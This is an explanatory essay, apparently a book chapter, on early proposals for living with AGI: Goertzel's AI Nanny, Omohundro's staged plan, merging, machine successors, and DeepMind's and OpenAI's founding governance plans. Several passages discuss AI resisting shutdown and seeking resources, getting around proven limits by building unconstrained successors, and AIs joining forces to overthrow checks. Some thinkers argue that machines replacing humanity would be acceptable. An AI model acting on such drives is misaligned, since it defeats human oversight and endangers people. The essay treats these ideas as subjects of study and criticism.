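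Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that whether a person's values survived a merger with a machine depended largely on the machine's design. An extension built on the same principles as the brain, and joined to it gradually, might leave those values unchanged, but a very different kind of program might not. They considered uploading the most promising form of enhancement, but mainly as a way to buy time. This was a fairly generous view of a rival idea, since Sotala worked at MIRI, which planned to design safe AI directly.

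Order also mattered, since a merger can't protect anyone if AGI comes first. Yudkowsky compared uploading to enlarging a live bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it healthy. He thought it would be much easier to learn how flight works and build a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered an opposing analogy, that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Yudkowsky's comparison has held up better so far, since companies have built very capable AI without copying anyone's brain.

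### Altman's looser version

In 2017, two years after he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote in *The Merge* that merging with machines was "probably our best-case scenario". Most of the guesses he heard in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075 (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation, *The Merge We're Not Ready For*). His idea of merging was much broader than Kurzweil's. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or they might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". By this standard, he thought the merge had already begun.

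Altman's reason was that humans and machines would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, because only one could be. He wanted a single team whose members all cared about one another's well-being. Otherwise, he thought, people might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

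Altman's argument for merging works better for brain electrodes than for chatbots, because close friends can still want incompatible things. A person who depends on a chatbot for advice has not gained any control over its goals. He also assumed that a machine would seek dominance, which people who hoped to design an AI's goals did not.

Later writers criticized the idea of a merger. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that the outcome Altman considered good would itself mean the end of the human species. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that the merger would happen unless people made a special effort.

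Altman has since put money into the idea. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his own brain-interface company. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats the deal as the commercial side of the 2017 essay. In public he has become more reassuring. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his later statement that he wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities that would replace them. The two statements are consistent if merging counts as elevating people, but the later one leaves out the possibility that people could end up as the bootloader.

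### Sharing the world under law

Some researchers hoped that people could stay as they were and deal with machines much as they deal with other people. J. Storrs Hall, whose *Beyond AI* came out in 2007, wanted relations between people and machines to be economic, with the same rules of property and reciprocity for everyone. He doubted that an AGI would work on improving itself on its own, because it would do better, like anyone else, to concentrate on what it was good at and trade for the rest. But he accepted that a community of AGIs trading with one another might improve quickly and leave humans behind.

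Hanson thought people worried too much about what AGIs would value and too little about whether they would obey the law. He compared humans to pensioners. Younger workers could band together and take pensioners' savings, but they don't. If AGIs respected property in the same way, humanity could retire on a small fraction of the world's wealth and let the machines have the rest.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were not convinced. They cited the economist Gregory Clark's account of Britain's working horses. There were 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the combustion engine had spread. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Humans would be better protected than horses because they own property, but a much smarter trading partner could still talk them into one bad bargain after another, without breaking the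 law, until they had nothing left.

Pensioners also live under courts and police that other humans run. If machines became far more capable than people, someone would have to make the machines obey, and humans would no longer be able to.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed giving that job to a machine. He first used the phrase "AGI Nanny" in October 2010, while replying to readers on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. One reader had asked whether someone could use Goertzel's design to build a robotic kamikaze. Goertzel said yes, and hoped that well-meaning people would build a powerful AGI first and use it to stop such things. He suspected that without some kind of nanny, another technology would wipe out humanity well before anyone solved the problem of Friendly AI.

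In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) developed the idea of an AI that would keep things under control for a while. He thought that nobody could halt technological progress, that it would let ever smaller and less talented groups do ever more damage, and that governments were too slow to keep watch. He believed a Friendly superintelligence would solve the problem, but that nobody had any idea how to make one. The more modest AI nanny seemed to him much easier to build. It had to be temporary because he did not want to hold technology back for good.

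The Nanny would have enormous powers:

- It would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes.
- It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical places.
- It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes.
- It would use these powers to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods, and to stop anyone from developing a technology that could prevent it from doing its work.

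Goertzel wanted to build several limits into its goals:

- It would be strongly inclined against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions.
- Within 200 years, it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

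He admitted that 200 was a more or less arbitrary number. If people still did not know how to create a good singularity by then, they could start the Nanny again.

The Nanny resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop, except that it would be less intelligent and would have a fixed term. Goertzel called it only "mildly superhuman", but a gap like the one between apes and humans would not be mild for the humans under it. Sandberg's complaint about the Sysop also applies to the Nanny, which would need a vast amount of information about everyone in its care.

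Goertzel, who called himself a rebel who hated bosses, wrote that his own proposal irritated him. He compared the Nanny to government, which he thought "odious" but necessary. Setting up a Nanny would take either unusual cooperation among the great powers or a single group willing to install it without asking anyone. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had started work. Another worry was that its builders might add a secret password that made it obey only them. Goertzel replied that other people would probably capture and torture the builders for it, and he thought an open, international project would make this less likely.

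One critic told Goertzel that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. Goertzel found this "wholly implausible". He thought the hard part of Friendliness was making an AI keep its goals while it rewrote itself into something massively more intelligent, and he had designed the Nanny never to rewrite itself in this way.

That answers only half of the objection. Yudkowsky had separated the problem of keeping an AI's goals fixed from that of choosing them, and the Nanny avoids only the first. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that it would still need a precise set of goals to stop other AIs from taking over and avoid harming people in the process. They could not tell whether those goals would be easier to write than the goals of an AI with more freedom.

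The rule about majorities shows why, because to follow it the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan if they knew about it. This is a smaller and easier version of coherent extrapolated volition, since the Nanny would not have to imagine people growing wiser. But it would have to decide what counts as a single action, how much people would have to know, and what to do when their answer depended on how the plan was described. Goertzel called specifying goals a "tough" problem and had no complete solution. He relied on an instruction that the Nanny listen to corrections, and he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

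Goertzel conceded more the following year. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee Friendliness and hoped instead to improve the odds. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that a Nanny might behave unpredictably, and that an AGI that dramatically improved itself might be easier to build than one that didn't. If so, a less careful team could build a self-improving AGI first. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* considers both a Nanny that only postpones the singularity and one that prevents it permanently.

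Goertzel said he had no idea what should follow the AI Nanny, and that the purpose of the delay was to find out. He wanted to make many copies of himself, some of which would stay roughly as he was but never die, while others would fuse with vastly more powerful minds. His friends, his family and everyone else could do the same, or remain ordinary humans if they preferred. This fits *A Cosmist Manifesto*, his 2010 book of practical philosophy, whose main values are joy, growth and choice.

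### Omohundro's stages

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Omai Systems, also wanted machines to help protect people from other machines, but he did not want to put one of them in charge. Omohundro, in *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, a talk he gave in 2011, began with a difficulty. People would probably need the help of advanced AI to make advanced AI safe. His solution was to work in stages:

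- Engineers first build AI systems that can solve problems but have strict limits. They prove mathematically that each system will run only on certain hardware, use only certain resources, shut down under certain conditions and improve itself only in certain ways.
- These systems help to design more secure computers and networks, including a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious AI.
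- They also help people to work out what humans value, so that engineers can give better goals to the next and more powerful generation.
- Finally, they study how humans and many kinds of AI could live together, and look for social contracts that everyone would have reason to keep.

He wanted all this to happen slowly, because people would face hard moral choices along the way and need time to make them well. He declined to call himself a supporter of the singularity for the same reason.

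In an interview published in April 2011, Goertzel asked Omohundro about the Nanny. Omohundro agreed that the world would need some such protection, but said it had to be strong enough to work without becoming a threat itself. He preferred an "ecosystem" of many different AIs that kept one another in check, each free to do as it liked with a limited amount of matter and energy. He thought a single ruler might work, but that a mistake in its design could quickly become impossible to undo. He acknowledged that many small AIs could join forces and overthrow the ecosystem, and he hoped to build AIs that wanted to cooperate.

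Omohundro's earlier research gave a reason to distrust the Nanny. He had argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Goertzel replied that the argument applied to AIs that had to compete with equals for survival, and the Nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro did not limit his argument to such AIs. An AI without rivals can still use more computers, and it can still do its work better if nobody turns it off.

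His own plan relied heavily on proof. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought proof was the only way to be highly confident in a system, but they warned that a proof can fail in practice if its assumptions are wrong. Attackers have broken methods of sending secret messages that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs did not describe the real systems accurately. An AI might also obey a limit on its own intelligence but build another AI without one.

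### Who wanted machines to take over?

Moravec had been writing about robots as humanity's "mind children" since the 1980s. He expected them to outgrow humans and, as the phrase suggests, felt some affection for them. But he thought people should use their governments to delay the handover, because in an unregulated market more efficient robots would squeeze humans out of existence. He wanted to tax the robots' industries to support people for a long time, and he wanted laws requiring AGIs to be safe and obedient.

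In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis described a coming conflict over whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far beyond the human level. "Terrans" put humanity's survival first. "Cosmists" want to build artilects even if humanity disappears as a result, and ask why anyone should regret being replaced by beings who are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps kinder. De Garis later added "Cyborgists", who hope that merging with machines will make the conflict unnecessary. He considered them deluded, for the reason he gave about the grain of sand.

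He thought replacement was more or less inevitable, and he encouraged people to adopt a philosophy that made it desirable. He also argued that the fate of the inhabitants of one planet hardly matters when our galaxy alone has hundreds of billions of stars.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich similarly argued that human extinction would not matter if machines could carry on the good side of humanity without the bad. He pointed out that people wipe out other species, and he thought evolution had also inclined them to rape, racism and the abuse of children.

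Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, took a calmer view. He regarded humans as one stage in the universe's development towards greater complexity, with AI as a later stage. He did not base this on human wickedness, as Dietrich did, or recommend that people hurry to make way for AI. By contrast, Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, feared that technology would make humans obsolete and therefore wanted to give up much of it.

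Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Musk had a well-known argument on the subject at a party. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Page held that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk reacted strongly against this. A speciesist favours their own species just because it is theirs, as a racist favours their own race. A reader's comment under the post says that Page made the remark late at night and that the two men had been drinking.

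Most of what people know about this exchange comes from Musk, who has often told the story, and from others who share his worries. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded an AI safety organisation that Musk helped to fund, described it in a 2017 book. These accounts are good evidence that the argument happened and made a deep impression on Musk, but weaker evidence of what Page believed. Page may have been stating a settled view or trying to win an argument at a party.

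### Would a successor value anything?

Page's charge is fair if the machines have everything that makes human lives worth caring about, because preferring humans would then be hard to justify. Bostrom argued that they might not have it. A civilisation of highly intelligent machines could lack consciousness, and might then build great things with nobody there to enjoy them. Humans also value humour, love, music, friendship and many other things because valuing them once helped their ancestors survive. Machines with a different history might have none of these tastes.

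Machines that succeeded humans might have only some human values. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that shared most of them but did not care about novelty. It could fill the solar system with minds that had the same wonderful experience over and over.

One reply is that a very intelligent mind would not settle for a worthless goal. Goertzel had some sympathy with this view in his debate with Muehlhauser. He said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse struck him as a stupid goal for an AI, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. Goertzel had already admitted that his definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, did not rule out an intelligent AI with such a goal. Bostrom used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general claim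 that an AI can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

Some valuable things might survive even so. Alexander noted that an AI that cared only about making paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make more. This gave him some hope for science and curiosity, but he was less hopeful about art and music, which may depend on peculiarities of human brains and on the way people show off.

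Another reply, from Hanson, was that human values keep changing anyway. He pointed out that each generation finds the next one's values strange, and he saw the conflict between humans and AGIs as more of the same. But children have human brains and grow up among humans, so they inherit a great deal without anyone planning it. For this reason, Goertzel and Omohundro hoped to raise AGIs within human culture. Omohundro warned that machines would probably come to think much faster than their teachers, which would make it hard to keep the two together. Goertzel wondered whether a nonhuman mind could ever really understand things like family or poetry, which get much of their meaning from the rest of human life.

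Dietrich avoided this problem by assuming that the machines would have only humanity's good qualities. But somebody would have to decide what those qualities were and build them in, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues were trying, without success, to learn how to do that. Creating good successors therefore requires solving much the same problem as ensuring that humans survive.

Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted that humanity's distant descendants might be very unlike people today, but they saw no reason why anyone alive now had to die to make room for them. De Garis's argument about the size of the galaxy does not provide such a reason. If one planet among hundreds of billions of stars is too small to matter, the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving it to the people who live there.

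## What did DeepMind's founders plan to do once they had AGI?

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science. When Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, his business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In an interview at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled that people were "quite confused", but said the founders had meant it. They did not promise people new bodies, as Kurzweil had, or plan to put a machine in charge of the world for up to two centuries, as Goertzel did.

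Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that the company had kept the same mission statement since it opened in November 2010. Hassabis had first mentioned DeepMind in public that August, in a talk at the Singularity Summit. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel had said there the year before that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

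### The two steps

Hassabis said at Stanford that he meant building AGI when he talked about "solving intelligence". He also hoped to learn what intelligence is along the way, and then to use AGI to study the human mind, including consciousness, creativity and dreaming. He used "everything else" to mean the big questions in science and medicine, from the nature of time to the treatment of disease. There were too many for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists in every field work faster.

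Hassabis thought the second step would follow from the first because he wanted a program that could learn. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using rules that experts had written for chess, and it could do nothing else. Hassabis was more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car. DeepMind began with a program that learned old Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without being told where the ball was. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, it could not win a single point at Pong. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the founders were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and eventually it won games. He reasoned that if a program could learn almost any task this way, it could learn to help with science.

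Hassabis said at Stanford that the second step had since become much broader than science and medicine, and gave productivity as an example. Before 2020, he had already told the *Observer* newspaper that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. He listed the economy, like cancer, as a problem for AGI to solve. The two steps did not cover how AGI would affect wages, who would own it, or which government, if any, could tell its owners how to use it.

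Hassabis had thought about society as a technical problem since he was at school, when he told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. He later tried to build such a simulation as a video game, *Republic: The Revolution*, but this was harder than he expected and his studio released a pared-down version.

Hodson pointed out that social problems differ from games because games have a score, which shows whether a program playing Pong, for example, is improving. In climate policy, people disagree about what the score should be. A program designed to keep carbon dioxide down would make different choices from one designed to keep an oil company's share price up, and somebody would have to reconcile the people who wanted these different goals. A more intelligent program might find better compromises, but it could not decide for those people how much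 each side should give up.

Hassabis has tended to hope that technology will make such agreements less necessary. In TIME's 2025 *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said he saw no way to solve climate change except through more technology, because he did not expect people to act together quickly enough. He imagined that in ten years or more, AI might have cured all diseases and people might be "traveling the stars".

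By 2026, he was saying openly that much of the planning remained to be done. He told the Davos meeting that what follows AGI is "uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum (2026). At Stanford, he said that economists should start designing a new kind of economic system, since people had designed all the existing ones for a world of scarcity, and that philosophers would have to think about meaning and purpose. He also said he had considered the consequences from the beginning because he was planning for success, though the two steps leave out most of any such thinking.

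He was more definite about what kind of AGI to build first. He wanted a tool that was not conscious, or at least did not seem to be. Scientists could use the tool to work out what consciousness is and how to test for it, and society could then decide whether to build machines that appeared conscious. He called that step a "second Rubicon" and thought people might choose not to cross it.

### Legg's plan for funding safe AGI

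Legg had written more about the dangers. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg ended a London talk in October 2009 with what he called a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg also published a blog post that year, *Funding safe AGI*, about how an organisation could improve the odds of a good outcome.

In the post, he described how the Singularity Institute looked to him from outside. It seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, had any hope of making a safe one. Legg thought this meant "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and would almost certainly fail. He proposed something more like a venture capital firm:

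- A parent organisation backs several promising teams.
- It drops teams that fail to make progress and takes on new ones with new ideas.
- In the background, researchers develop general ideas about AGI safety.
- When one team starts to make serious progress, the organisation concentrates on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Nobody in 2009 knew which approach would lead to AGI, so a project could spend twenty years proving one design safe, only for someone else to build AGI with a different one. Legg's plan avoids this risk. It also lets researchers study a system that exists, when they can say much more about the safeguards it needs.

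Yudkowsky thought safety work had to start earlier than that. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and showing it results that would make its AI safe. He did not insist that MIRI build the AI itself. But if an AI's safety depends on how it represents its goals, its designers may have to choose the whole design on that basis. A team that has already built something else might have to start again.

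Legg's parent organisation would be better placed than an outsider with a stack of papers, because it would control the winning team's funding. But it would also have picked that team for its speed, perhaps after dropping a slower team with a safer design. And it could take its time over the last stage only if nobody outside the organisation was close behind.

DeepMind became a single company rather than an investor in many, but by 2019, according to Hodson, its teams of programmers were competing on an internal leaderboard to see whose software did best in virtual worlds. This resembles Legg's idea of backing several teams, except that the leaderboard ranked programs by performance, not safety.

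### One careful group

Hassabis hoped that a single group would take the last steps to AGI. According to Mallaby's biography, he never belonged to the singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a singleton, in this case one project without serious rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. He occasionally talked about gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on creating a safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the secret camp in New Mexico where physicists built the atomic bomb, and to the space station in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*, whose young hero Hassabis strongly identifies with.

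This recollection probably comes mainly from Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby also interviewed rivals and an estranged co-founder, who had less reason to flatter Hassabis.

Hassabis gave his own version in 2022 on *DeepMind*, the company's podcast, when Hannah Fry asked whether DeepMind might have a responsibility to pause. "Potentially", he replied. He had always imagined a "gray zone" shortly before AGI, when AI systems would start to feel interesting and strange. A system might have an original idea, produce a scientific theory that held up, or come up with a problem that it wanted to solve. He thought it might then be best to stop pushing forward and bring in the world's best mathematicians and scientists to study the systems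 closely and try to prove mathematically what their limits were.

Hassabis's plan combined parts of the two that Legg had contrasted. He would wait for a real system before making the greatest effort on safety, as Legg would, but he also wanted proofs and a single group in charge, as the Singularity Institute did.

The pause would work only if the warning signs appeared early enough for the scientists to finish their work. The signs might not appear in a clear order, or at all. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had already used strategies that no human had discovered when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and nobody proposed a pause. Originality comes in degrees, so somebody would have to decide how much should trigger the pause. It is also unclear why the mathematicians should wait for the gray zone before starting work, especially since Hassabis thought AGI might be less than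 ten years away.

A company that paused alone could also lose its lead to its nearest rival. To prevent this, Hassabis would need either an agreement among all the leading companies or no close rivals. He did not expect the world to cooperate fast enough on climate change, and an agreement to stop building AGI would require companies to give up what they believed was the most valuable technology in history. So the simplest way to make the pause possible was to keep the best researchers on one carefully controlled team.

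### The ethics board

The founders tried to secure that control when they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014 for $600 million. Accounts differ on why they sold. Hodson reported that the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby writes that it was under growing financial pressure after Thiel decided by late 2012 not to invest any more. Mallaby's account is probably closer to how the decision looked from inside the company, because he had far more access to Hassabis, who had refused to speak to Hodson. Both agree that Google's computing power was a large part of the attraction.

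Facebook was willing to pay more, but Hassabis rejected its offer because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis also rejected an offer from Musk.

In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior barristers in London. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it came to exist, so Google could not simply take it. Another source told him that all three founders were on the board. Neither company published the members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement, though it said that ethics had been a priority from the earliest days.

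As Hodson describes it, the agreement settled who would control AGI and left the board to work out what to do with it. It also seems to have required someone to decide when AGI had arrived. If AI became more general gradually, Google could build it into one product after another without anyone recognizing when to involve the board.

DeepMind's safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to help keep a single AGI project safe. They heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting, and by the end of the year both had helped start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis was angry. In Mallaby's telling, he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Musk has often said that he feared a big corporation would control AI, but he had also tried to buy DeepMind himself and was still bitter about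 losing it.

### Project Mario

The founders also began to doubt that the 2014 agreement was enough. Starting in 2015, they tried to give DeepMind a legal structure that would prevent Google from having sole control of AGI, an effort that became known as Project Mario.

The founders' first option was for DeepMind to become a separate company under Alphabet, the new parent company that Google was creating for itself and its more speculative businesses. This would have given DeepMind more freedom but left it with the same owner. The founders then worked on leaving Google, at least partly, as what they called a "global interest company", which would serve the public as well as its investors. Later they turned to a legal form that nonprofits use. In Britain, this is usually a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it or collect its profits. *What's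 going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists both a partial spin-out and a nonprofit structure among the options that DeepMind's leaders put to Google.

Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI, now offered $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. Hodson reported that DeepMind lost £282 million (around $360 million) in 2017, so Hoffman's money would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate. Alphabet companies were also paying DeepMind £54 million a year for its services and supplying the computing power that had persuaded Hassabis to sell. An independent DeepMind would have had to find another company willing to do the same, and might have come to depend on that company as it had on Google.

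The founders' strongest leverage was probably that their researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson thought Google would rather leave the researchers alone in London than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But the founders could not take the company with them if they left, because Alphabet owned it.

During the talks, Google took over one part of DeepMind. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He appointed an independent panel of well-known people from health care and technology to review the work, and promised that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, Google created its own health division. Five days later, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals, it announced that DeepMind Health would join the new division.

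DeepMind said that its contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed, and that Google could not use the data for other products. But the panel could not stop the takeover. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show. According to several people who knew about it, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it had been more radical than Bracken expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality to the company and could criticise it in public. The Ethics Board, unlike the health panel, had a contract behind it, but that contract would help only if somebody was willing to enforce it against the company that paid everyone's salaries.

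Alphabet called off the negotiations, in which DeepMind's founders had asked for protection from Google's control, in late April 2021. DeepMind would stay inside Google. An ethics board would review its work, but according to Singh, most of that board's members would be Google executives.

Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt not to fall behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and it had been an immediate success with the public. "This is wartime", Hassabis told Mallaby. He took charge of the combined group, which gave him more researchers and computers, but he now had to deliver products.

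Google also moved away from one of the conditions of the 2014 sale, that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2026, Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind. He described trying and failing to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything it wanted, including autonomous weapons.

### Hassabis looks back

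At Stanford in 2026, Jonathan Levin, the university's president, asked Hassabis how the plan was going. Hassabis said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well" and that the technology was perhaps even better than he had imagined twenty years earlier. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the clearest example of this progress.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated three-dimensional shape, which affects what it does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years. After about fifty years, biologists had put roughly 150,000 shapes into their main public database, out of some 200 million known proteins. Most people thought it would take another ten or twenty years to get enough data or good enough algorithms to predict the rest.

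Hassabis had wanted to work on protein folding since he was a student, when a friend kept talking about it over games of table football. He started the AlphaFold project as soon as he returned from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering in a game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. A protein can fold in even more ways, and his team hoped a program could learn to narrow these down the same way.

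AlphaFold could predict a protein's structure in seconds, so DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins and gave the results away through the European Bioinformatics Institute. Each prediction came with an estimate of how reliable each part was. Hassabis said about three million researchers in 190 countries now use AlphaFold. Some of them work on diseases that drug companies neglect because the patients are poor, and they can start designing a drug without first spending years on the structure. Hassabis thought DeepMind could have charged a great deal for the data, but he also thought no single organisation could have found all the uses for it.

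AlphaFold is good evidence for the second step of the plan, although DeepMind built it before completing the first. It is a specialised system that predicts protein structures, and it cannot hold a conversation or manage a laboratory. DeepMind therefore solved one important part of "everything else" without having AGI. The problem also suited DeepMind's methods. A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy, which gives a program a definite target, and biologists had already collected about 150,000 known structures. No similar collection of correct answers exists for problems such as running an economy.

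Hassabis said there should be twenty successes like AlphaFold, and that his field had to stop talking about curing cancer and actually cure it. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, hopes to cut the time needed to discover a drug from years to months.

But he called the conditions in which companies were building AGI far from ideal. The companies were in perhaps the most ferocious competition ever, and the United States and China were also racing each other. He compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab leader wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but a lab that took longer to make its system safe would lose ground to one that didn't.

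He said that ideally he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas, tested everything carefully and tried to understand each step before taking the next. This is a more open version of the secluded centre he used to talk about. Many governments fund CERN and its scientists publish their results, while the laboratory in New Mexico was a secret military site that belonged to one country.

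Hassabis accepted that AGI would then have arrived later, perhaps by ten years. About 150,000 people were dying every day when Yudkowsky wrote his plan in 2000, or almost 550 million over ten years. If AGI can cure every disease, as Hassabis expects, it could save many people who would die during such a delay. Hassabis replied that people would not have had to wait for most of the benefits, because other scientists could have used the central project's ideas in the meantime to build specialised systems like AlphaFold and cure diseases. AlphaFold shows that this is possible for at least one major problem. How much of the delay such systems would make up for depends on how many other problems are like protein folding.

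Hassabis blamed chatbots for ruining this plan. He said the only scientific surprise of the previous fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, had worked for language. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. He now suspected that language contains more information about the world than linguists had thought. He also thought that some of a chatbot's understanding came from the people who rate its answers, because their ratings carry a little of their real-world experience into the system. Once language models worked, companies could improve them with engineering and money, and they had a product that almost anyone might buy.

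This explains why the race became so fast and expensive, but Hassabis had lost the chance of a single AGI project long before. OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and its backers included people who took the dangers of AGI as seriously as he did. They also wanted a careful group to build it, but they did not trust one that belonged to Google. A CERN for AI would have had to persuade people like Musk that its leaders should be in charge, and DeepMind had failed to do this even after inviting him onto its board.

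In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis called for an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. This plan did not require everyone to join one project. Testing would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory once the tests had been shown to work. The AI industry would provide most of the money, but independent experts would sit on the board. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. This is close to the pause he had described in 2022, except that a regulator would organise it. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that other lab leaders agreed with the general idea and that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

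## What did OpenAI's founders think would keep AGI good for everyone?

Hassabis hoped one careful group would build AGI. OpenAI's founders worried about what that group, or its parent company, would do after building it. In 2015, they planned to build AGI in a nonprofit, publish their research and spread the results so widely that nobody could use AGI to dominate everyone else. Within four years, they decided to share less of their science and to take money from investors, mainly because they had come to believe AGI would cost billions of dollars. They still promised that AGI would benefit everyone, but keeping that promise now depended much more on who controlled OpenAI.

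### The theory of 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a LessWrong compilation of court exhibits and messages that OpenAI published in its defence.

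In June, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. His proposed governance was less distributed, since a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide how to use it when that was not obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

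In November, Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better, but the others wanted a nonprofit. He also told them to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

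When OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December, its plan for a good outcome had three parts:

- It would have no shareholders. The founders wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good result for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they thought this would be easier if it did not have to make money.
- It would be open. Researchers would have strong encouragement to publish their papers and code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world.
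- It would spread AI among many people. The founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", which would help people pursue their own goals.

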